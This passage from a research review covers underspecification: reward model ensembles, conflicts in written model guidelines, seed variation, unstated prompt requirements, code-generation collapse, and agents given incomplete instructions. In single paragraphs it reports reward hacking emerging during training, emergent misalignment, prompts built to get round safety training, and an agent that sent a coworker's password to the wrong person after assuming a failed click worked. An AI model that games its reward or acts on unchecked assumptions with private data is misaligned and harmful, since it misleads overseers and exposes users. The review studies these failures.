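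Some faults appeared across most or all of the reward models. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble as the reward, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, and the same was true for three of its five members used individually. The data didn't settle whether lists were better, and most of the reward models favoured them, so averaging couldn't correct the fault.

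People had slightly preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts, and training against the ensemble doubled the summaries' length. This is closer to a structural conflict than to underspecification, because length also helps slightly to predict preferences in held-out comparisons. Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles reveal uncertainty about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but that all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

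### Later evidence about reward models

Later researchers have mostly looked for ensembles that need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share one underlying model and differ only in their final layers, or that average the parameters of several reward models. But sharing the underlying model removes the variation between pretraining runs that made the best ensembles work. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data from one pretrained model and found that their scores still differed by more than constant offsets. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier work that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors once optimisation begins.

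A reward model can also inherit value biases from the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, trained with the same preference comparisons and settings. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love". The two language models already differed in this way before preference training.

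The gap narrowed with more comparisons and became small at roughly 100,000. But a large gap remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the original language model. Llama and Gemma differ in data, design and developer, so switching between them changes much more than switching seeds does. Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds in their own experiments, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

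Balanced preference data does not always produce a balanced assistant. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama to lean to varying degrees towards Democratic or Republican answers to survey questions, then trained each version on an equal mixture of the two. Further training to imitate example answers could bring every version back to about equal alignment. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, left each version close to its earlier leaning. An equal mixture does not push a model in either direction, so under this method its earlier training largely determined its opinions.

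### Disagreement under written guidelines

Companies also write documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their assistants should behave. They use these to guide training, for example by having a model grade answers against the written principles. The documents can include requirements that the preference comparisons don't cover, but their principles may conflict or give too little guidance for a case.

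To find such cases, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had language models write a user request that set the two values against each other. They also produced versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. The assistant must choose between doing as asked and giving sound business advice.

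After removing unusable requests, Zhang and colleagues gave the remaining 410,000-plus to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and matched each model's response to a point on the scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for each of the two values and used the larger as the disagreement score. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A score can reach that level when six models are rated 1 and six are rated 4, or when eleven are rated 6 and one is rated 0, so a high score doesn't always mean a broad split. In a varied subset of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement.

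They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public guideline they found. Three language models judged each response and flagged it, by majority vote, as breaking the guideline or being unclear. The middle row below is 100% minus the other two rows.

| Flagged responses | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
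|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some but not all | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the bottom row. They argue that if five very different responses all break the guideline, the guideline is probably at fault. Such cases were 4.6 times as common among requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly as among random requests. Some of the cases they read involved a contradiction. Under the Model Spec, assistants should assume good intentions and also avoid helping with harm, so an assistant breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses a risky question with a plausible research use. Other cases depended on interpretation, such as what counts as an objective point of view on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions.

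### Whether disagreement shows a gap

These results suggest that disagreement only sometimes reveals underspecification, since only the top row corresponds closely to it. In one case from that row, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges accepted all the responses, so the guideline didn't require the more helpful ones.

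When OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, though, the judges usually accepted some responses and flagged others. If the judges were right, the guideline ruled out some of the responses and at least one model had failed to follow it, which suggests imperfect training more than a gap in the text. Contradictory principles are a different problem, because no response satisfies all of them and the text leaves open only which one to break.

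The judges often disagreed with each other. Pairs of them agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and their overall agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). In the range where OpenAI's models disagreed most, a majority vote flagged all five responses in 9.7% of cases. Counting a response as flagged when any one judge objected raised this to 49.4%. The judges' disagreement may show that the guideline is unclear, as Zhang and colleagues believe, but it also makes the number of faulty passages very uncertain.

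The assistants also differ for reasons unrelated to any guideline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences between providers may come from pretraining data, alignment data and the companies' separate guidelines. Some differences are deliberate. Claude 4 Opus refused more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology, largely because Anthropic had added a filter for biological risks to Opus. Comparing only OpenAI's models rules out differences between developers, but the models still differ in size and training.

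Some of the disagreement between assistants may also be random variation between runs of the same model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled fixed models with five seeds and found that, at temperature 1, the decision to refuse or comply changed on 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model.

Agreement between models can also hide a problem in the guideline. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals broke the Model Spec's instruction to present any point on a spectrum of opinion but fit its emphasis on factual accuracy. Because all five models refused, a search for disagreement would have missed this tension.

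### Repeating post-training with new seeds

The closest counterpart to the deep learning experiments would be to repeat an assistant's post-training (the stages after pretraining) with only the random seed changed, then compare how the resulting assistants behave. Few studies do this, and those that do typically use two to five seeds.

Chang and colleagues made the largest comparison, with 150 models. They combined 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. They gave each model more than 3,000 prompts designed to get round its safety training, sampled 20 responses to each, and corrected the results for sampling noise. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between models that differed only in the post-training seed. The correlation fell to 0.811 with a different pretraining seed, and only slightly further,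 to 0.779, when the pretraining data differed as well.

The post-training seed accounted for about 19% of the variation between models in how often they refused overall, but it barely changed which prompts they refused. A company that repeated only post-training would therefore see its models refuse much the same prompts each time, and might wrongly conclude that its safety data had determined which ones. As with Jordan's image classifiers, the seed alone doesn't determine the result. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the average correlation rose only to 0.844.

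Changes late in pretraining can also affect how an assistant behaves. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave copies of one model different text for about the last 1% of pretraining, then identical post-training. Chang and colleagues report that the copies' refusals were similar after training on example answers but differed after the preference training that followed.

Post-training seeds have larger effects on some other behaviours. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds to reason in Greek. Every version reasoned in Greek at similar length, but the share of responses that left out the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. The seed made more difference than any change to the data or method in the study. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models more harmful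 with all five seeds, but the size of the increase varied. The largest gap was in a small Llama model, whose harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three random seeds to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists describe in people. The scores varied moderately between seeds, but their averages closely tracked the original fine-tuned model's scores. The seed seems to have changed the strength of the biases more than their overall pattern.

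Reinforcement learning adds randomness of its own, because the model learns from answers it has sampled. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two different rewards and three seeds each. Under one reward, a behavioural measure was positive with two seeds and negative with the third, and results varied more between seeds than between rewards. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks and found that the onset of reward hacking depended partly on chance, as well as on the model's initial tendency and the training settings.

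In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one such task, looking for solutions that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This suggests that the bad behaviour isn't a chance result of one training run, but the search may have missed solutions that are easier to reach from a different pretrained model.

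## What language models do when a prompt leaves requirements out

Preference training leaves an assistant with habits, such as opening an answer with a summary. When a prompt omits a requirement, these habits largely determine whether the answer meets it. A travel assistant whose prompt doesn't mention visas may remind users about them for every trip, for some trips or never. The developer also needs to know whether editing the prompt or updating the model will change this behaviour.

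### Sixty requirements, stated or left out

Yang and colleagues chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They drew up 20 requirements for each. About a third came from published prompts. GPT-4o generated the rest, either by brainstorming or by criticising smaller models' answers. A requirement stayed on the list if at least one of three people marked it as important.

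The researchers wrote 20 prompts per task. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, chosen so that every requirement appeared in ten prompts. Each model answered 100 test requests with every prompt. Each requirement had its own checker, either a short program or a language model following a written plan, which decided whether each answer met the requirement. A person who reviewed 1,095 of these decisions agreed with 95.6% of them.

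The main comparison used Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Accuracy, the share of answers that met a requirement, was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt left the requirement out, and up to 93.1% lower in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of the combinations of model, prompt and missing requirement, at least 98% of the answers met the requirement anyway. This share depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

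| Unspecified requirements | Share of cases with at least 98% accuracy |
|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Apply to every request | 53.2% |
| Apply only to some requests | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Found by brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Found by criticising answers | 21.5% |

Developers had apparently written down many things that the models would have done without being asked. Models least often met the requirements that developers were most likely to miss, such as a weather warning that only some trips need. But the low figure in the last row is partly a result of the method, since those requirements came from faults in other models' answers. Including more of them would have brought the overall figure below 41.1%. When Yang and colleagues added two tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the figure was 25.1%.

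The scoring also overstates how well the models meet conditional requirements, because the checkers count a requirement as met when it doesn't apply. If one travel request in five calls for a visa reminder, a model that never gives one still scores 80% on that requirement.

### Changes to the prompt and the model

Accuracy on an unspecified requirement also depended on what else the prompt contained. Its standard deviation across prompts averaged 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. With 100 test requests and independent mistakes, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the other instructions must have affected accuracy. Part of the difference from stated requirements may be a ceiling effect, since accuracy already close to 100% has little room to vary.

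Conflicts between instructions explain much of the variation that remained for stated requirements. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners can follow made models less likely to describe the code's error handling. When Yang and colleagues excluded every requirement that showed signs of conflict, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 points for unspecified ones. One of the least stable unspecified requirements was a section on safety for solo travellers, which didn't conflict with anything else in the prompt.

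Yang and colleagues studied updates by comparing three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three versions of Llama 3. Accuracy on a given requirement usually stayed about the same or improved after an update, but it declined in 22.9% of the comparisons. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unspecified requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. On the two additional tasks, the rates of regression were 4.3% and 2.3%. The researchers suggest that newer models follow explicit instructions better but have different defaults. Developers are also less likely to notice a change in defaults, because they rarely test for requirements they haven't written down.

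### Why stating everything isn't enough

Putting every requirement in the prompt can make models less likely to meet each one. When a prompt stated only one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some of the drop came from conflicts between requirements, but GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81.3% without an obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

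Even in prompts that stated many requirements, models met stated requirements more often on average than missing ones. On the two additional tasks, they met 78.5% of the requirements in prompts that stated 19 of them, but only 59.5% of those left out of prompts that stated half. These results don't justify leaving requirements out by default. It is more useful to find out which requirements the model already meets unprompted, since stating those takes up space that could be used for others.

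Yang and colleagues tested two programs that use the requirement checkers to improve a prompt. One asks a language model to rewrite the prompt several times and keeps the version with the best accuracy over all the requirements. Its rewritten prompts put related requirements together and in a more logical order. The other program decides which requirements to state. It represents a prompt as a list of switches, r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where each switch is 1 if the prompt states that requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and looks for

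r* = argmax f(r),

where f(r) is the average accuracy over all the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out. Nineteen requirements allow more than half a million combinations. The program tries only nine, using the results so far to choose the next.

When the starting prompts for Llama 3.3 contained 19 requirements, rewriting them raised accuracy by 5.8 points and selection raised it by 3.8. Selection also shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The gains varied by task, and neither program gained a full point on the travel task. Rewriting did not depend entirely on the separate checkers. On the code task, a standard optimiser that gives each answer a single grade from 1 to 10 did almost as well once it could try 60 prompts, which used about the same resources as trying nine prompts with the full set of checkers.

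The requirements chosen also depended somewhat on the examples used to choose them. Selections made from two training samples had an average overlap of 0.754, where 1 means identical. Several selections may therefore work about equally well, much like the models in a near-optimal set.

Both programs need a list of requirements, and finding the missing ones takes work. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer notices every violation. Each answer then has a 10% chance of revealing the gap. The chance that none of N answers reveals it is 0.9^N, so the developer must read 29 answers for a 95% chance of finding it. If the developer overlooks half the violations, the number rises to 59.

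### Does prompting amplify the problem?

Yang and colleagues claim that prompting amplifies the underspecification already known from machine learning pipelines. Developers usually write prompts by trial and error, adding an instruction when they see a bad answer, so they find only the missing requirements that show up in the few answers they read. Prompts and models also change often, sometimes without the developer's knowledge, and any change may alter how the model handles requirements the prompt leaves out.

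The experiments don't test this claim directly, because they compare stated requirements with unspecified ones, not prompts with pipelines. The standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts can't be compared with the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between seeds, because the tasks and measures differ. The results on updates do support the point about change. A supplier can change the model behind a travel adviser overnight, whereas a hospital's retinal classifier stays the same until someone replaces it.

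Prompts probably have more gaps than pipelines, and less stable ones, but each gap is easier to close once someone has found it. A developer who notices that visa reminders are missing can add a sentence to the prompt, and models usually follow an instruction that doesn't have to compete with many others. The developers of the retinal classifier would instead need photographs from the new camera, or some other way to change its training.

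The models in the main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Yang and colleagues report that their findings also held for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they tried their optimisers on a coding agent built on Qwen3. The agent's prompt, taken from a public collection, listed 25 requirements for building websites, but its code met only 44.1% of them. Rewriting raised this to 53.5%, and selection raised it to 47.4% with a prompt less than a third as long. The coding test shows that newer models can still miss stated requirements, but it doesn't measure how consistently they meet unstated ones.

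Research on programming suggests that the effect of a missing requirement depends on what else the prompt contains. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) weakened or removed requirements in two sets of programming tasks. The changes substantially reduced success on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, but had almost no net effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The competition problems repeat much of their information in constraints, examples and input formats, so a detail removed from one place often still appears in another. Changes to the wording consistently improved results on 69 of the competition problems, which suggests that parts of the original descriptions had misled the models.

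### When every sample gives the same reading

Yang and colleagues collected only one answer per request for each prompt, so their results don't show whether a model would answer the same request differently a second time. Programming tasks are convenient for studying this variation because running two programs on the same inputs shows whether they behave alike. Richter and Papadakis used three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B). Their largest experiment used 378 tasks from MBPP, a collection of Python exercises for beginners.

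Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had already used GPT-4 to rewrite these exercises to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Five researchers judged 85% of the new versions natural and 93% to contain the intended flaw, and the team corrected the others by hand. One exercise asks for the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version omits "triangular", and a model given that version wrote a function that expects the user to supply the area of the base. The contradictory versions are a slightly different problem, since no program can satisfy every statement in them.

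Richter and Papadakis looked for semantic collapse in four steps.

1. The model writes a program for the task at a temperature of 0.8, which leaves some randomness in the output.
2. The researchers run the program on a set of test inputs and record what it returns.
3. The model writes another program from the same prompt. If it returns the same results on every input, it joins the first program's cluster. If it doesn't, it starts a new cluster.
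4. Sampling stops when a second cluster appears or when the model has written k programs. If there is still only one cluster, the task counts as collapsed.

The exercise that asks for the maximum of a mixed list shows what the clusters represent. Given the list 3, 7.5, "pear", 5, a program that looks for the largest number, whole or decimal, returns 7.5, and one that looks for the largest whole number returns 5. If the model wrote both kinds, they would fall into different clusters and reveal the ambiguity. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the first kind, and the developer wanted the second. Richter and Papadakis call a collapse like this detrimental when the shared behaviour fails the developer's tests, as it does here, and benign when it passes them.

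The study measures inconsistency as the chance that two of a model's programs return different results on a randomly chosen test input. Underspecification raised inconsistency by a factor of 2.79 on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But all ten of a model's programs were still indistinguishable on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on which of the three models wrote them.

These results are compatible because missing information made Claude's behaviour inconsistent on only some of the tasks. Its inconsistency on the ambiguous MBPP tasks averaged 15.8%. The 59.8% of tasks that collapsed contributed nothing to this average, so the remaining tasks must have averaged about 39%.

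Some of the published figures are hard to explain. If each program were an independent draw from an unchanging model, each additional sample would be less likely than the last to reveal the first disagreement. But Claude's collapse rate on ambiguous tasks fell by 13.5 points between one sample and five, and by 26.7 points between five and ten. Qwen3's rate fell from 73.0% at ten samples to 23.8% at 25. The results for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on incomplete tasks also include identical success rates at all four sample sizes, which looks like an error. The exact collapse rates are therefore uncertain. There is better evidence that collapse is common, since it appeared in all three models and still affected at least 23.8% of MBPP tasks in every version at 25 samples.

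An independent study with older models also found that most repeated answers agree. Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Clarity Is Not Assumed*, 2026) introduced one of four kinds of ambiguity into programming tasks and had models write five programs from each description. On ambiguous versions of HumanEval tasks, 28.29% of pairs of GPT-4 programs differed in which tests they passed, compared with 14.09% on the clear versions. Ambiguity roughly doubled the disagreement, but more than 70% of pairs still agreed. This measure somewhat understates disagreement, because two programs that fail the same test with different wrong answers count as agreeing.

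### How often the shared reading is wrong

Collapse matters most when the shared reading isn't the intended one. The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini with ten samples per task. The last two columns show how often the model is correct when it writes a single program from the underspecified description and from the original.

| Underspecified tasks | All ten programs alike | All ten alike and wrong | Correct, underspecified | Correct, original |
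|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 36.4% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 11.2% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 11.0% | 71.4% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 31.9% | 25.2% | 28.1% |

On ambiguous MBPP tasks, nearly half of the collapsed cases were wrong, compared with about one in seven on HumanEval. Richter and Papadakis explain that the HumanEval and LiveCodeBench descriptions contain sample inputs and outputs, which make up for some of the missing information. Agreement is therefore better evidence of a correct reading when the prompt contains examples.

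Models sometimes collapse onto a wrong answer for reasons other than missing information. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 32.4% of the original LiveCodeBench problems, slightly more often than on the underspecified versions. These problems are hard, and the model probably made the same mistake repeatedly. On MBPP, however, wrong collapses rose from 11.1% with the original descriptions to 23.0% with the ambiguous ones, and this increase of about 12 points is the better estimate of the harm done by ambiguity.

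Even these additional cases aren't all failures of reasoning. A program counts as wrong if it doesn't do what the original exercise required, and a rewritten description may give no clue to what that was. A competent programmer might interpret the description the same way as the model, but could also ask what was meant. A model that returns the same program ten times gives the user no sign that the description was unclear.

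### What ten matching programs rule out

A model that produces ten matching programs may still produce others that follow a different reading of the request. Rearranging Richter and Papadakis's formula for identical runs gives an upper limit of 1 − δ^(1/k) on the total probability of other readings after k matching samples, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 26% after ten samples, 11% after 25 and 5% after 59. If one program in ten followed another reading, ten samples would miss it about 35% of the time.

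Larger samples soon become expensive. Richter and Papadakis estimate that solving the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $13 with ten samples per task. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 samples per task and cost more than $391. Raising the temperature also exposes more alternatives, at no extra cost. On the original LiveCodeBench problems, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced GPT-4.1-mini's wrong collapses from 38.5% to 30.1%.

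The limit applies only to readings the model produces. A reasonable reading can still have almost no chance of appearing, even if the model writes three hundred programs.

The clusters also depend on the inputs used to compare the programs. Two programs that treat whole numbers and decimals differently will look the same if every test list contains only whole numbers. Richter and Papadakis used the benchmarks' own test inputs in their main experiment, but a user with a vague request has no such tests and would probably ask a model to write the inputs. When they used model-written inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrong collapses became 3% to 14% more common on most sets of tasks but fell by about half on underspecified LiveCodeBench problems.

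### Disagreement as a sign of an ambiguous request

Several tools use disagreement between a model's samples to decide when a request is unclear. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes that a request is clear if the model's programs all give the same outputs, in which case it returns one of them. If the outputs differ, it groups the programs by their outputs, shows the model one from each group, and has it write questions for the user about the differences. For example, if some programs sort a list in ascending order and others in descending order, the tool would ask which order the user wants.

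The tool asked questions about 140 of 427 MBPP problems. Ten people answered them, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The participants saw the test cases used to score the programs, so they may have known the intended behaviour more exactly than a real user would. Still, the tool did better than one that asked questions about every request, which reached 73.77%.

This method misses an ambiguity when semantic collapse makes every program resolve it the same way. In the mixed-list exercise, for example, the tool never asks about whole numbers if every program returns the largest number of either type. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations with the tool using GPT-4.1-mini, with a second language model that knew the intended program playing the user. The tool returned a wrong program without asking anything in 23.0% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks and 49.7% of the contradictory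 ones.

Disagreement between programs can also lead the tool to ask the wrong question. Suppose two programs both return the largest number, which isn't what the user wanted, but treat an empty list differently. The tool would ask about empty lists, and after the answer every program would agree on the wrong reading. In the simulation, the share of ambiguous MBPP tasks with a wrong collapse rose from 23.0% before any questions to 48.7% at the end. By then every task had settled into a single cluster, so all the remaining failures counted as wrong collapses, including those that had started as disagreements. The increase therefore doesn't mean the questions made the programs worse.

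The questions helped on every set of tasks. Success rose from 36.4% to 51.3% on ambiguous MBPP tasks, from 32.7% to 51.3% on incomplete ones, and from 71.4% to 82.9% on HumanEval, close to the 84.1% for the original descriptions. The gain was only 2.6 points on contradictory MBPP tasks and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. Disagreement is useful evidence when it appears, because two programs that return different results can't both be what the user wanted. It also shows where the programs differ, so a question can be specific.

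Asking a model directly whether a request is ambiguous works less well. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, only about half of the descriptions that models called ambiguous were. Claude 3.5 caught more than 96% of the ambiguous ones in most tests, but mainly because it called nearly everything ambiguous. Larbi and colleagues found that the correlation between models' judgements and the truth ranged from −0.1 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both studies used older models than Richter and Papadakis did, so newer models may do better.

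Methods based on disagreement also produce false alarms. GPT-4's programs conflicted in 14.09% of pairs even on clear HumanEval tasks, probably because some programs contained ordinary mistakes. On another set of tasks, programs from CodeLlama, a weaker model, conflicted slightly more often when the descriptions were clear (50.12%) than when they were ambiguous (47.62%). For a model that often fails, disagreement mostly indicates that the task is hard.

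On HumanEval, ambiguity increased disagreement less between different models than within GPT-4 alone. Programs from five different models conflicted in 36.45% of pairs when the task was ambiguous and in 30.60% when it was clear. Ambiguity therefore added about 6 points of disagreement between models, compared with 14 points within GPT-4. Using different models may reveal readings of the task that no single model would produce, but the models also make different mistakes, which makes the extra disagreement harder to interpret.

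### Adding information that the samples lack

Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, describe SpecFix, a tool that looks for disagreement but also compares the programs with any examples in the prompt. It measures disagreement by semantic entropy,

−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of programs in each cluster. If 18 of 20 programs fall in one cluster and two in another, the entropy is about 0.33 using natural logarithms. If all 20 agree, it is 0. The tool rewrites the description when the programs disagree or when they fail the examples.

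One case shows why the examples matter. A task asked for a function that deletes "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. The prompt included an example that fitted only the first reading, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. Because the programs agreed, their entropy was 0, and a tool that relied on disagreement would have accepted them. SpecFix detected that they failed the example and added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once. The model then wrote a correct program every time.

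For GPT-4o on HumanEval, SpecFix raised the success rate from 82.0% to 87.6%, a relative gain of 6.8%. A version designed only to reduce disagreement gained 0.9%, and one that used only the examples gained 4.2%. So most of the benefit came from information the user had already supplied but the model had not used. SpecFix can't help with a collapse when the prompt has no examples or every reading fits them.

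*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) points out that earlier studies of clarification mostly measured the overall improvement in the code and revealed little about which kinds of ambiguity models recognise or miss. An average gain can therefore hide a class of requests for which the model never asks a clarifying question.

Another approach is to decide in advance what each type of request should contain. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) finds that the loss from underspecified prompts can be reduced only slightly without knowledge from the user. Its method infers guidelines for each type of task that list what users should specify. A model can also use these guidelines to ask for missing details, which raised the success rate on incomplete MBPP tasks by 33 points.

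Such questions can arise even when the model's programs agree. A guideline that told users to say which types of value a list may contain, and which of them count, would lead to the right question about the mixed list even if all ten programs returned 7.5. Similarly, the checkers that Yang and colleagues built compare each answer with a list of requirements, so they would detect a missing visa reminder even if every answer omitted it. Both methods miss any requirement that nobody has listed.

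## What tool-using agents do with incomplete instructions

A tool-using agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file before the user finds out how it interpreted the request, whereas a program written from a misread request does no harm until someone runs it. The agent also makes many decisions in one task, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

The harness is the software that runs an agent's loop of tool calls and results. In simplified form, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) writes one step of the loop as

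aₜ ~ π(· | g, Hₜ, oₜ).

At each step t, the model π draws the next action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the instruction g, the agent's current observation oₜ, such as a tool's output, and the history Hₜ of earlier observations and actions. Suppose an agent has to prepare a payroll, and the instruction doesn't say which month's attendance file to use. If the agent opens the April file at step 2, that choice is part of the history from step 3 onwards, and every figure in the payroll depends on it. Two runs can therefore produce very different payrolls because of one early choice, but the results can also be similar if the model nearly always opens the same file first.

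An agent can keep acting on an early assumption even when it could see that the assumption was wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two coworkers about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed on the screen. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Its assumption was about the state of the screen, but an agent could carry forward a guess about a missing detail in the same way.

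### Four kinds of missing information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents failed on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which agents do office work. The paper distinguishes four kinds of missing information.

| Missing | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", without a reader or a length |
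| Constraint | The threshold, limit or method to apply | "List top customers", by revenue or by number of orders |
| Input | Which file, data source or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", without a name or location |
| Context | Background such as jargon, customs or the people involved | "Send the report to the team", without saying which team |

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts inputs as part of the context and uses "constraint" for rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it may open. The same word therefore covers two different gaps. An agent that doesn't know a threshold may produce the wrong list of customers, while one that doesn't know about a prohibition may produce the right list by reading private files. Below, "restriction" means a rule about what the agent may do.

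### Removing details and repeating the task

Pu and colleagues, who work at the company Scale AI, built a procedure that turns complete instructions into incomplete ones and tests the result.

1. A language model splits an instruction into separate pieces of information. It gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task fails without it) and for guessability (whether an agent could recover it). The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The exact name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nothing else reveals it. An equally critical input file scores 0.5 if the agent might find it by listing the folder.
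2. The model removes one or two pieces, either by deleting them or by substituting a vague or generic phrase. In one task the agent has to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue. The shortened instruction asks for a new background colour without naming one, while the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue".
3. An agent attempts the incomplete task three times, and the researchers record which checkpoints, or intermediate requirements, each attempt passes.
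4. They sort the incomplete versions into four classes by the results.

For 13 of the workplace tasks, the researchers made 233 candidate versions by deleting parts of the instructions, then tested them with an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Class | Result of the attempts | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None succeeded | 146 (63%) |
| Divergent | At least one succeeded, and the checkpoint results differed | 54 (23%) |
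| Benign | All succeeded | 15 (6%) |
| New task | None succeeded at the original task, but all completed the shortened one in the same way | 18 (8%) |

The last class excludes cases where the deletion leaves a different but clear request. For example, "Find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "Find all users", and the agent can't be blamed for doing that.

The 54 divergent versions may not be the only ones that varied between runs, because a version counts as outcome-critical whenever all three attempts fail, even if they fail in different ways. Checkpoint results therefore varied for at least 23% of candidates, and for as many as 86% if every outcome-critical version varied too. With only three attempts, some versions may also be misclassified. An agent that succeeds a third of the time has a 30% chance of failing all three.

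Not all the failures resulted from the missing information. Pu and colleagues chose the 13 tasks because models passed at least half of the checkpoints on average, but there were four tasks that none of the models used for the selection fully completed, even with the whole instruction. Any shortened version of those four would probably count as outcome-critical, whatever it left out. Of the 40 outcome-critical workplace versions in the final collection, Gemini 3 Flash had completed the original task for only 63%.

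The classes also depend on the agent, because one model can sometimes infer missing details that another can't. Among 31 coding tasks labelled outcome-critical, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% without asking any questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved none.

Agents did worse when details were vague than when they were deleted. At least one attempt succeeded on 19.2% of the versions with vague phrases, compared with 29.6% of those with deleted details. Pu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "the file" lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, and that a missing detail is easier to notice.

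### What questions recovered

The clearest measurements come from 100 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a test in which agents use tools from many services. Pu and colleagues ran each incomplete task with and without a tool for asking the user questions. A language model played the user; it had the full instruction and was told to reveal only what that instruction contained. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

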